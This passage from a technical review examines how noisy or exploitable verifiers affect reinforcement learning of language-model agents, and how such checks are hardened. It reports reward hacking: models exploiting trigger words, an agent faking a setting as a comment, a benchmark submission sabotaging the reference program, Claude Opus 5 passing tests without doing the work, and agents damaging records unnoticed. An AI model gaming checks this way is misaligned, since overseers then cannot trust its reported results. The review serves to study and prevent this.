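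Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation σ, the average gap in advantage is J/σ. Let p be the probability that the model gives an incorrect result. In the simplest version of the analysis, with small training steps, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, incorrect results become rarer. If it is negative, they take over. The last factor shrinks when p is close to 0 or 1, which means that the model learns little from tasks it almost always fails or almost always solves.

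Rad and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters that solved 12.8% of their Python problems before training. They used hidden and public tests to judge each program, then flipped some verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps.

| Correct programs rejected | Incorrect programs accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
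| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative. Even a check that accepted 70% of the incorrect programs improved the model slightly, while a check with a slightly negative J left it almost unable to solve the problems.

Rad and colleagues ask whether noise changes only how fast a model learns or also its final accuracy. Their theory predicts that, given enough training, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect check. The experiment cannot confirm this, because every model trained with noise was still behind when it ended. They leave open whether those models would have caught up.

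The two settings with J = 0.3 also ended at different accuracies. The formula explains part of this difference through σ. At the starting success rate, it predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast when all errors are false negatives as when all are false positives (own calculation, assuming all problems are equally hard). False positives add many rewards unrelated to correctness to the groups, which raises σ and shrinks every advantage.

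### Why the criterion fails for a loophole

The criterion assumes that every incorrect result has the same chance of passing. A loophole breaks this assumption because one kind of incorrect result passes every time, and the model can choose to produce it.

Suppose a check in the data report gives a reward of 1, accepts every correct report and rejects every incorrect one except an empty file with the right name. If such files make up one in a thousand incorrect reports, J is 0.999. But an honest attempt that succeeds half the time earns 0.5 on average, while the empty file earns 1 (own calculation). J compares correct results with incorrect ones, but the agent has to choose how to work before it knows the result. As the agent switches to empty files, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and J approaches 0, which a measurement of J at the start of training would not predict.

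In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and repeatable errors using long decimal sums, whose correct answers they could always compute. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, for 500 steps. Under a correct check, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, as did repeatable false negatives, even extreme ones. When the check rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models still had to get the sum right to earn their reward.

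Repeatable false positives had lasting effects. In one condition, the check also accepted answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it accepted nearly everything the models wrote, so the rewards within a group were usually equal, and accuracy stopped improving. In another condition, the check accepted any answer that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct check.

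The two words had such different effects because training reinforced a whole way of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", the models opened with that word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote something that resembled a program and gave an arbitrary number as its supposed output, without solving the problem.

This collapse is also a counterexample to the criterion. The check accepted every correct answer, so TPR was 100% and J = 1 − FPR could never be negative. For random errors with such a J, the theory predicts that the model will at worst stop learning, but this model forgot how to add.

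Egashira and colleagues trace the outcome to two properties of the *trigger*, the feature that makes the check accept a wrong answer. One is how often the trigger appears before training. The other is its *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would receive from a correct check. It is positive if those answers are better than the model's average and negative if they are worse. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers:

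- Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse.
- Triggers with a positive one usually led to a plateau, and even rare ones became more common as the model improved.
- Rare triggers with a negative one tended to die out, because the answers that contained them were usually not worth repeating.

The word "completed" in the log would probably belong to the plateau group. Scripts that do the work tend to write it after finishing something, so scripts that contain it should be better than average. An empty output file usually accompanies failure, which makes it more dangerous if agents already produce it often. These predictions extrapolate to agents from experiments on sums, where the trigger earned the entire reward rather than a small bonus.

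Even in this simple setting, the check's overall error rate was a poor guide to how well the models would turn out. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start of training than one that accepted them on both sides. But the models trained with the one-sided check ended up worse, apparently because it pushed their answers in one direction.

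*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that even the complete training log doesn't help a developer detect, after training, errors that the verifier accepted. A false positive appears in the log as a reward like any other, so the developer needs an independent judgement of which results are correct.

### How far the distinction holds

Gupta and Joshi's review supports the distinction between random and repeatable errors, with some exceptions. One model with 7 billion parameters scored 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems when the trainer flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. By contrast, a model trained against a judge that accepted certain opening phrases ended up replying "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. Against another model judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

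Random errors can still do harm. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when the trainer flipped 30% of the rewards, even though J was 0.4. Noise can also lower the final accuracy, however long training lasts, if a penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. The noise weakens the reward, so the penalty offsets it before the model reaches its best accuracy.

The review also has a weakness in how it sorts repeatable false positives. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They class the errors in Zhang's weak Python tests as not exploitable, but the models did produce incorrect programs that passed those tests and earned reward. These programs just did not become more common within 800 steps. If researchers can learn whether an error is exploitable only by training on it, the category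 describes past results more than it predicts new ones. Egashira and colleagues' two measurements and Li and colleagues' count of shared errors are attempts to predict exploitability, but they have so far been tested only on arithmetic.

Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi found no study of how errors in checks on agents' work affect training.

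### How finished agents use open shortcuts

There is more evidence about agents after training. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026) tests 13 models on tasks that require tools and have shortcuts past the grading scripts. Gupta and Joshi report that exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%, so even a capable model won't necessarily use an available shortcut.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, observed the same behaviour in June 2026. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. Such a model may discover a weak milestone check faster than the small models in the training experiments did. But neither result shows which rewards, if any, trained the models to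 take shortcuts.

### From final rewards to milestones

Only Huang and colleagues' agents received rewards for separate sub-tasks, and those were game-playing agents, not language models. In the other training experiments, the check applied to a finished answer, program or attempt. For language-model agents with milestone rewards, Wang and colleagues tested random false milestones in BEACON, but the agent could not cause them. Nobody appears to have given a language-model agent a milestone check with a known loophole and measured whether it learned to use it.

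There is good reason to think that agents in training could learn to collect false milestones. If the agent keeps its milestone credit, the update does not distinguish a false milestone from a false success. A group of failed rollouts in which only false milestones earn credit is then like one of Zhang's groups in which every passing program was wrong.

The outcome reward in the data report provides some protection, because a correct result still earns more than three false milestones. In these experiments, a false positive earned the models as much as a correct answer. Once every rollout in a group triggers all three checks, the bonuses cancel and the hidden test again determines what training reinforces. A plateau like the one Egashira and colleagues observed should then be temporary, provided that the agent still does the work as well as triggering the checks and that some rollouts succeed.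 If the agent replaces the work with the triggers before it has learned to succeed, no report in the group is correct and the outcome reward reinforces nothing.

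## Can a reward machine work with a detector that is sometimes wrong?

In a reward machine, each detected event decides which events count next, so a false milestone can affect later rewards as well as its own bonus. A few researchers have the machine use probabilities instead of assuming a perfect detector, so that a doubtful detection earns less than a certain one. Their method does well in small simulated worlds, but it relies on the detector's error rates, which an agent can change as it trains.

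### What one false event does

In the coffee task from the first section, a false "coffee" detection moves the machine to u₁, and it cannot return to u₀. When the robot then reaches the office, the machine moves to u₂ and gives a reward of 1 even though the cup is empty. The coffee milestone has no reward of its own, so the error affects only the outcome reward. A missed event is easier to repair because the machine stays in u₀ and the robot can go back for another reading.

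*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this way of using a detector "naive". This method works out each new machine state from the previous one and the latest detection, so one wrong state carries over into all later ones. Parac and colleagues cite earlier work in which such errors made agents skip necessary sub-tasks or pursue the wrong goal.

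The same can happen in the data report. Suppose the developer arranges the three checks as a reward machine that checks first for "completed" in the log, then for the output file, then for exit code 0, and gives a reward of 0.1 at each transition. This order offers some protection, since an empty output file earns nothing until "completed" appears in the log. But the line "0 of 6 months completed" triggers the first transition, and the empty file then triggers the second. These errors affect only the milestone credit because a separate hidden test determines the outcome reward.

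### From a detection to a probability

Parac and colleagues replace the usual labelling function with a *noisy labelling function*, which returns a probability for each event instead of a yes or no. They describe a sensor by its *sensitivity*, which is the true-positive rate from the previous section, and its *specificity*, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The calculation also needs a *prior*, the probability of the event before anyone looks at the sensor. Bayes' rule then gives

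P(event | sensor fires) = sensitivity × prior / [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)].

In their example, the robot moves on a grid of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine, so the prior is 2/108. The sensor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 99%. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, the robot reaches a coffee machine 200 times, and the sensor fires on 198 of those visits. It also fires on 1% of the other 10,600 visits, or 106 times. Only 198 of the 304 detections, or 65%, are therefore correct. The share is this low because squares without a coffee machine are so much more common that even a 1% error rate produces many false detections.

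If the log check in the data report had the same error rates and prior, a milestone worth 0.1 would add 0.1 × 0.65, or about 0.065, to the reward when the check fires. This credit depends heavily on the prior, as the table shows for a check with 99% sensitivity and specificity (own calculation).

| Prior chance that the milestone has been reached | Chance that a detection is genuine | Expected credit |
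|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 0.099 |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 0.092 |
| 2 in 108 | 65% | 0.065 |
| 1 in 640 | 13% | 0.013 |

In the last row, a check runs after each of 64 steps to find the step at which the agent reaches the milestone, which happens in only one rollout in ten. Most detections are false, even though the check is wrong only 1% of the time. A developer who runs a check after every step therefore needs a much lower false-positive rate than one who runs it once at the end.

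### Beliefs over machine states

With uncertain events, nobody knows for sure which state the machine should be in. Parac and colleagues therefore keep a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every machine state. To update it, they take every combination of an old state and a set of events, multiply the two probabilities, and add the result to the state to which that combination leads:

b′(u) = Σ P(L) · b(v), summed over all old states v and event sets L that lead from v to u.

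In the coffee example, the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.9998 to "no coffee yet". After the sensor fires once, it assigns 0.3486 to "no coffee yet", 0.6513 to "coffee in hand" and 0.0001 to "coffee delivered", since the square might also be the office.

The potential of a belief is the average of the states' potentials, weighted by their probabilities:

Φ̃(b) = Σ b(u) Φ(u).

The shaping reward keeps its usual form, γΦ̃(b′) − Φ̃(b). The belief depends only on the past, so this shaping is safe if the final potential is zero, as explained earlier.

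The developer still has to choose the values Φ(u) carefully. Parac and colleagues count the transitions on the shortest path from a state to the end of the task and give a higher potential to states with shorter paths. In their worked example, "no coffee yet" and "coffee in hand" both have a potential of 3, because their machine allows for a square that contains both coffee and the office, and the robot could finish in one transition from either state. Fetching the coffee therefore earns no credit. A developer who wants to reward that milestone has to set the potentials by hand.

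Parac and colleagues derive the task reward from the agent's belief too. The reward is 1 for finishing the task and −1 for ruining it, such as by stepping on a decoration. At each step, the agent receives the change in its belief that it has finished the task, minus the change in its belief that it has ruined it. Over a rollout, the intermediate beliefs cancel and only the first and last remain, so the total reward is almost exactly the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure.

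This has the same form as a kept potential, but it is the task reward itself. The designer therefore cannot set it to zero at the end, and any error in the final belief becomes an error in the outcome reward. Parac and colleagues also assume that the environment reveals with certainty whether a finished rollout succeeded. Their algorithm uses this information to learn the reward machine, but trains the agent on the belief. In the data report, the hidden test provides the same information, so the designer has no reason to replace it with a belief.

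### What the discount does to faking

If the probabilities are correct, the credit for a detection is right on average, because a false detection earns 0.065 too much, a genuine one earns 0.035 too little, and these errors cancel over many detections. But the agent receives the same 0.065 in both cases, so the calculation makes the bonus smaller without rewarding real work more than fake work.

A smaller bonus reduces the incentive to give up on the report. At 0.065 per check, faking all three earns 0.195, so by the formula from the second section, faking beats honest work when honest attempts succeed less than 11.5% of the time, down from 16.7% (own calculation). The smaller bonus does not help when every rollout in a group fails and only one contains a false milestone, because the size of the bonus cancels out when GRPO computes advantages. Probabilities change the ranking in such a group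 only if some detections are more credible than others.

### Results in simulated worlds

Parać and colleagues also learn the machine itself in their complete system, *Prob-IRM*. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) had tested an earlier version only on grid worlds. Prob-IRM turns each recorded rollout into ten versions in which each event either happened or didn't, drawn at random according to its probability. A program then searches for a machine that explains as many of these versions as possible while staying simple. It searches again when the beliefs at the end of recent rollouts disagree too much with the actual results.

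Parac and colleagues tested the October 2026 version in two simulated worlds. In OfficeWorld, the grid with the coffee machines, the agent has to deliver coffee, deliver both coffee and mail, or visit four places in order, depending on the task. In WaterWorld, the agent steers a ball among twelve moving coloured balls and has to touch certain colours, mostly in a fixed order. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where the first two sensors were.

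They set the noise by *sensor confidence*, the chance that a detection is genuine, and tested values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. With the prior from the coffee example, even a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5% (own calculation). None of the main experiments therefore tested error rates as high as those of many checks on language-model agents.

Parac and colleagues mainly compared their method with ISA, an earlier method that also learns the machine but treats every detection as true. They also trained one agent with a handwritten machine and another with a recurrent network (a network with a memory) in place of a machine.

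- In OfficeWorld, ISA did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. On the four-place task, it failed to converge under noise. Prob-IRM solved all three tasks at confidences of 1.0 and 0.9. At 0.8, it did worse on the four-place task because of one difficult set of maps.
- In WaterWorld, Prob-IRM solved all three tasks at every noise level. ISA again got worse with noise on the two shorter tasks. It failed on the longest even with perfect sensors because its search for a machine ran out of time, so that result says nothing about noise.
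- The recurrent network solved none of the OfficeWorld tasks reliably and only the two shorter WaterWorld tasks.

Prob-IRM usually came close to the handwritten machine but took longer to train, since it first had to find a machine that worked.

Prob-IRM works less well on longer tasks. When Parac and colleagues varied the number of places to visit at a confidence of 0.8, agents did well with up to three places, began to struggle with four and did drastically worse with five. They attribute this to the chance of recording a successful rollout without any sensor errors, which falls exponentially with the number of events. If each required detection has an 80% chance of being genuine, all three are genuine in 51% of cases and all five in 33%, before counting false detections elsewhere in the rollout (own calculation). Prob-IRM needs enough clean examples to learn the machine. A developer who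 writes the machine by hand doesn't need those examples, but the machine can still make false transitions.

A simpler alternative is *thresholding*, which treats an event as certain when its probability exceeds a fixed value. Parac and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 on the coffee task, with all the relevant sensors at a confidence of 0.8. The 0.7 threshold worked well, but the 0.9 threshold rejected every detection, so the system could not learn a reward machine. This shows that thresholds are easy to set wrongly. Belief updating also worked well, and it needed no threshold.

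Noise in all the sensors caused a different problem for belief updating. A false coffee detection followed by a false office detection raises the belief in "coffee delivered" to about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 (own calculation). The algorithm ends a rollout once the belief in a final state reaches 0.5, so the rollout would stop and give a reward of about 0.64 for a delivery that never happened. Even without these errors, a little probability can move into the final state at every step and add up over a long rollout.

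In this experiment, Prob-IRM did better with noisy sensors than the handwritten machine, even though the handwritten machine described the task correctly. According to Parac and colleagues, probability built up more slowly in the final state of the machine Prob-IRM learned, so fewer rollouts ended too early.

### When one error counts many times

Updating a belief step by step treats each detection as new evidence, which is wrong if the detector keeps making the same mistake. Parac and colleagues show this with the coffee sensor. If the robot stays on the same square and the sensor fires three steps in a row, the belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although the robot has learned nothing new.

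Li and colleagues had studied the problem earlier with a mining robot that has to dig up gold and bring it to a depot. The robot cannot tell gold from pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks like it, and has only a probability for each square. If it digs on a square with a 0.3 chance of gold, its belief that it has gold becomes 0.3. After a second dig on the same square, step-by-step updating gives 0.51, and after k digs it gives

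1 − 0.7ᵏ.

The correct belief stays at 0.3, because either every dig on that square yields gold or none does. If the robot treated the digs as independent, it would be 96% sure after nine of them.

In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained agents on this task with errors of different sizes. Thresholding worked while the errors were small, but failed once an error was large enough to put a square in the wrong category. Agents with step-by-step beliefs did poorly overall and usually dug on the same square repeatedly. A third version of the agents counted repeated digs on one square as a single piece of evidence and handled the errors much better.

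The agents learned to dig repeatedly even though their training reward came from the true events and they got no reward for a false belief. The belief was only an input to their choice of actions. If milestone credit depends on the belief, as it would with Parac and colleagues' shaping, digging again is rewarded directly, so the incentive to repeat it should be stronger.

In another of the 2022 examples, the detector makes no error in the usual sense. A cleaning robot must make sure several kitchen chores are done, but it cannot see the kitchen from the hallway. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, so 1/3 is the best possible estimate. But after t steps in the hallway, step-by-step updating gives a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ that a given chore has been done at some point. In the 2024 experiments, agents trained with such beliefs often stayed in the hallway instead of entering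 the kitchen.

Thresholding has its own weakness when the agent can choose what the detector reads. In the same experiments, an agent had to drive through a crossing without running a red light. Its camera faced forwards, so it could not see the light while reversing. If the light is green more often than red, thresholding treats an unseen light as green. The agent often reversed through the crossing without waiting. It still received the true penalty for running a red light, but only later, and the machine state did not indicate that anything had gone wrong. An agent at a command line has a similar option if it can keep error messages out of the log that a check reads.

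Li and colleagues (2024) train a network that reads the whole history of a rollout and predicts the machine's state directly, instead of adding up separate detections. The network can learn, for example, that a second dig on the same square adds nothing. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents that always knew the true events, and the mining robot learned to dig on several different squares. Li and colleagues also prove that, when the agent can't see the whole environment, this is the only one of their three methods that can always arrive at the correct belief, given an ideal model. The other two can fail even if every detection is the best possible estimate.

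The network needs a lot of labelled training data. For each of their three main environments, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 rollouts and labelled every step with the true events and machine state. They warn that the network is specific to one task and may do badly on transitions that were rare in its training data.

Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem of repeated errors but report that it had little practical effect in their experiments. This may be because their standard simulated sensors make errors that are random and independent from one reading to the next. In another test they used trained classifiers, which presumably give the same wrong answer whenever the robot returns to a square. These classifiers were good at recognising coffee but poor at recognising decorations. Both Prob-IRM and the handwritten machine fell short of the best possible performance in this test, although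 the higher overall error rate may also have contributed.

### Would this work for language-model agents?

None of these papers trains a language-model agent with a noisy reward machine. In the closest test, Li and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o as the detector. It judged events in images of the traffic-light task without special training and did nearly as well as a detector trained on the true events. But they ran this test on recorded rollouts of a randomly moving agent, so no agent could learn to exploit GPT-4o's mistakes. They also mention earlier work that applied reward specifications of this kind to text-based games, using the naive method and only events that the agent could observe.

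Part of the approach would carry over easily. A hidden test can provide the reliable final result that Parac and colleagues assume, and a developer can write the machine by hand. The list of events is usually short, so updating the belief takes almost no compute.

Repeated evidence would need more care. An empty output file is still there on the next step, so a check for its existence fires again. If each firing updated the belief that the report is finished, using the coffee figures, that belief would reach 0.96 after three steps, and the discount for uncertainty would almost disappear. For a file, the trainer can prevent this by counting the evidence again only when the file changes. It is harder to decide how much new evidence ten similar log lines provide, or ten verdicts from the same model judge. Errors are also correlated across checks, since one short script can set off all three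 in the data report, but Parac and colleagues treat the events as independent given the sensor readings.

The larger difficulty is that Prob-IRM gives each sensor fixed error rates. The robot can choose where to go, but it cannot make the coffee sensor less reliable. A language-model agent can make a milestone check less reliable by producing the sign more often without doing the work.

Suppose the log check runs once per rollout, with 99% sensitivity and specificity. At the start of training, 10% of rollouts clean all the records, so 92% of detections are genuine and each receives a reward of 0.092. The agent then learns to write "completed" in 90% of the rollouts in which it has not cleaned the records, so only 11% of detections are genuine. A trainer that uses the original error rates still gives each detection 0.092, more than eight times the correct average of 0.011 (own calculation).

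The developer could estimate the error rates again during training, but this requires judging independently which rollouts reached the milestone. Even with up-to-date rates, an agent that cleans the records receives the same 0.011 as one that only writes the word, because the check finds the same word in both logs. The first agent can receive a higher reward only if the check tests something that differs between the two, such as the records themselves.

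## How are the checks themselves hardened?

Most ways of hardening a check make it read something closer to the milestone, such as the cleaned records instead of the log. Others stop the agent from influencing what the check reads. All of them take time, and most also make the check reject some correct work.

### Content and behaviour

Testing a file's contents rather than its existence removes false positives such as the empty report, but the contents can also be a surface sign. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes an agent that had to make a Linux service wait for a disk before starting. The agent added the required setting as a comment, which has no effect, but the verifier's text search still found it. In another task, a script had to clone a disk image. The agent replaced the copying with a hard link, which gives the same file a second name. The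 verifier's byte-for-byte comparison passed because both names referred to the same file.

Behavioural checks could have caught both. One check could start the service without the disk, and the other could change the original image and test whether the "clone" changes too. These checks take longer to write and run than a text search, and they can damage the agent's work unless the trainer runs them on a copy.

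A content check also needs an expected value from outside the rollout. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studies workflows that span several applications, using automatically generated checks for each step and for the final result. Of 135 final checks, 76 referred only to values computed during the run, so they would accept a total that matched the agent's table even if the table was wrong. The researchers therefore computed the expected result from the values in a known correct run. This method requires a correct run for every task.

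### What changed, and what did not

Comparing snapshots from before and after a rollout, as LegacyWorld does, catches unrequested damage only in the parts of the state the snapshots cover. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models damaged records 20 times in a task about a change request. In 18 of those cases, they left the request's status alone but altered something else, such as its description or closing notes. The benchmark's own verifier scored all 18 runs as successes, and only a comparison of the whole state revealed the damage.

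*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies this method to 507 business tasks, comparing the final database with the correct one. Agents can take the steps in any order and recover from a failed call, but a duplicate ticket or a change to an unrelated record counts as an error.

Someone has to decide in advance which changes are allowed. According to *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), this means specifying which object the agent may edit, which fields may change, and whether it may notify anyone. This is harder for a milestone in the middle of a task, when the agent may have left temporary files and unfinished work. A full comparison would reject these, so protecting a short list of things, such as the original sales records, is more practical.

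Comparing states also cannot distinguish between two methods that leave the same state. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task that requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it. Inside the task's container, the result looks the same as it would after an ordinary deletion, so no change to the verifier can fix the problem.

### Committed changes

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark of 2,910 short tasks on web pages, requires the agent to commit its changes. In one task, a page shows three similar tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter the invoices to show late payments in euros, then click that table's own "Apply" button. The verifier checks that both filters are active and were applied with that button, and that the other two tables remain unfiltered. An agent therefore fails if it selects the right filters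 but never applies them, or if it filters the wrong table.

Each task also lists incorrect states that are close to the right one, and the verifier must reject them. A person completed every task twice, which confirmed that at least one correct route passes.

Like draft selections, requests should count only if they take effect. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that tried to resolve a ticket under the wrong person's name. The system refused, and the agent then made a correct request. A check that counted requests would have recorded a forbidden action that never took effect. SWE-MILE applies the same principle by giving no credit for failed commands.

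A check of the committed state gives the same result for an agent one click away from success as for one that never started, so it is too strict when the milestone is choosing the right filters.

### A fresh process and unseen inputs

A program may pass a test by using answers stored in it or something the agent left on the machine. Running it in a new process, on inputs the agent has not seen, removes many of these false positives. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a fluid-simulation task whose verifier gave full marks to a 134-line program that simulated nothing. The program evaluated exact formulas from the task's specification and set an error measure to zero. Test cases with no formula in the specification would have exposed the program.

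The measurement must also be independent of the agent's code. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) has a separate agent compute every score with a standard program, on test data that the tested agent cannot reach. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found shortcuts to a higher score in 24 tasks of the AutoLab benchmark. In 19 of those tasks, the cause was a flaw in the evaluation software or hidden data that the agent could reach. The paper recommends using new secret inputs for every run and keeping no files between runs.

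Submitted code can sometimes interfere with the test while it runs, and new inputs alone do not prevent this. KernelBench, for example, scores a program by its speed relative to a reference program. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, one submission found the reference in the computer's memory and made it do useless calculations before each measurement, so the submission appeared to be 93,862 times as fast. The repaired verifier runs the two programs in separate processes.

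A fresh environment takes time to start, and it can reject a correct script that relies on a package the agent installed earlier.

### Tests out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the tests can make any of them pass. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* prevents this by keeping the tests in a separate sandbox and grading there. When the agent finishes, the system copies in only the files on a list of expected outputs. It creates the first version of this list automatically by running a reference solution and recording which files change.

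Claude Opus 5 tried to pass 102 Terminal Bench tasks without doing the work. When the researchers told it about published exploits, it succeeded in 95.4% of attempts before the separation and 18.3% afterwards. When it could read the verifier's code, its success rate fell only from 99.3% to 96.1%, because moving the tests does not fix gaps in what they check.

The choice of which files to copy also matters. In one task, the agent had to repair a function in an astronomy library. The system at first copied the whole project folder, so tests that the agent had rewritten replaced the real ones. A later version copied only the file containing the function. But a short list can leave out a file that a correct solution needs. In another task, a proposed list worked for all 11 stored solutions but omitted a file that a new correct solution depended on.

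Expected answers need the same protection. ComponentBench keeps them inside the page's program, outside the text and structure that the agent can read. A message appears once the agent reaches the correct state, which suits a benchmark, but an agent in training might learn to try options one by one until it appears.

### Earlier milestones first

A reward machine makes some milestones depend on others, and a developer can do the same with a simple condition. If the cleaned records must pass their own check before the report earns credit, an agent can't earn that credit by inventing figures.

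This protection works only as well as the earlier check. It also multiplies false negatives. Suppose a task has five ordered milestones and each check recognises 90% of genuine ones, independently. An agent that completes everything then gets credit for the fifth milestone only 59% of the time, compared with 90% without the ordering requirement (own calculation). Agents that do the steps in a different valid order also lose credit. No experiment seems to isolate the effect of this technique.

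### Several checks at once

If two checks each accept 10% of the failures and their errors are independent, requiring both to accept reduces the false positive rate to 1%, but it also lowers the true positive rate. If the generated programs and the model judge in Ning and colleagues' work made independent errors, requiring both to accept would reduce the false positive rate from the programs' 3.5% to 1.1%, and the true positive rate from 77.8% to 76.7%. The difference between these rates, J, would rise only from 0.743 to 0.756 (own calculation).

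If both checks read the same evidence, their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the data report had a fourth check that searched the log for "success", the agent could pass it by adding one line to its three-line script. Combining checks helps most when an agent can't satisfy them all with the same trick, for example when one reads the records and another runs the program.

### The verdict "unknown"

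There may be too little evidence to tell whether a check has been met. Counting such cases as failures creates false negatives, and counting them as successes creates false positives, so Gao's system (October 2026) has a third verdict, "unknown".

In 30 completed runs on simulated business tasks, the check returned 23 passes, two failures and five unknowns. In the five unknown cases, the agent had correctly asked for clarification but received no answer, so the right next step was unclear. A simpler check of the final result marked all five as failures.

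Gao also took the records of 192 runs of a shopping-returns task, 187 of which had succeeded, and hid the fields needed to judge them. The ordinary checker marked all 192 as failures, while the version with a third verdict, "unknown", gave that verdict to all of them.

The same error can happen by accident. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), the test software could not run tests with parameters and counted them all as failures. This caused more errors than wrong tests, which made up only 0.7–2.3% of the total. The researchers noticed the fault when a model rejected the bug reports it had received.

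Training still needs a numeric reward for each rollout, even when a check returns "unknown". If that result leaves existing credit in place, an agent could learn to delete a log that would have caused it to lose credit for a milestone.

### Testing a check before training

The easiest test is to run the milestone check on the untouched starting state, where it should not pass. This would catch checks like the ones in τ²-bench that pass an agent that does nothing. Running the check on a reference solution tests for the opposite error, failing correct work. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 tasks that no agent had solved honestly and first checks whether the task author's own solution passes. If it doesn't, the agents' failures reveal little about their ability.

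Deliberately broken solutions are a harder test of a check. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* changed values in the middle of correct runs 17,857 times. Checks on later steps and on the final result caught 5,534 of these errors, and a comparison with the correct output caught another 6,394. Neither caught the remaining third. *LoLBench* (2026) had language models write 1,688 wrong solutions to software tasks, each violating some part of the specification, and used them to find gaps in the tests. One version of the tests caught 61% of the wrong solutions and another caught 96%, presumably before and after the researchers added tests. The 96% probably overstates how well the tests would catch new errors, because the researchers had used these same solutions to improve the tests.

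Broken solutions only contain errors that somebody thought of, so developers also tell an agent to pass the check without doing the task. Zhong and colleagues automate this with three models. A "hacker" looks for an exploit, a "fixer" changes the verifier to block it, and a "solver" attempts the task honestly. The change stands only if the solver still passes, and then the hacker tries again. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* adds the separate sandbox, a model that reviews each change, and a requirement that the new verifier accept all stored correct solutions.

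In the astronomy task, the hacker first disabled the function that compares results. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, but the hacker's next submission overwrote it while the tests were running. In later attacks, the hacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early, and each attack led to another repair.

Over 15 rounds, this loop reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate without hints from 30.1% to 12.1%, although the hacker and fixer used a weaker model. Letting the hacker read the verifier's code was important. But an attacker that could read the final version's code still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. The evaluation also allowed only three attempts per task, far fewer than an agent gets in training. The researchers didn't train agents on the hardened tasks, so their results don't show whether such agents would learn fewer shortcuts.

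One audit before training may not be enough, because the agent improves during training. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) notes that a gap in a check can be harmless when a developer writes the check but exploitable later. It proposes a cycle in which model judges look for undeserved passes, trace each one to the weakness that allowed it, and judge new runs after the weakness is repaired.

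A separate agent can also inspect a check without attacking it. In *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes a task with its environment, hidden answer and verifier. A second agent rebuilds the environment twice, compares the two copies, and assesses whether the scoring is objective and executable. It returns tasks that score below 80 out of 100 for repair, and accepted tasks took an average of 2.67 repair rounds. Rebuilding the environment guards against checks that depend on accidental differences in the starting state. But the second agent doesn't attempt the task, so it may miss a verifier that runs without errors but accepts wrong work. People then reviewed every accepted task.

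### VeriEvolve: learning from a wrong result that passes

In *VeriEvolve* (October 2026), Li, Yuksel and colleagues had a model write the checks and then use agents' mistakes to improve them. They worked mainly with 30 file-handling tasks from the MCPMark benchmark. They measured the results with the benchmark's own handwritten verifiers, which they hid from the models.

VeriEvolve begins with the instruction and the starting files. A model describes several possible final states: some correct, some plainly wrong, and some wrong in one way that is easy to miss. Software creates each state, and the model writes a program, the *evaluator*, to tell the correct states from the wrong ones. The evaluator must accept at least 90% of the correct states and reject at least 80% of the near misses before VeriEvolve freezes it.

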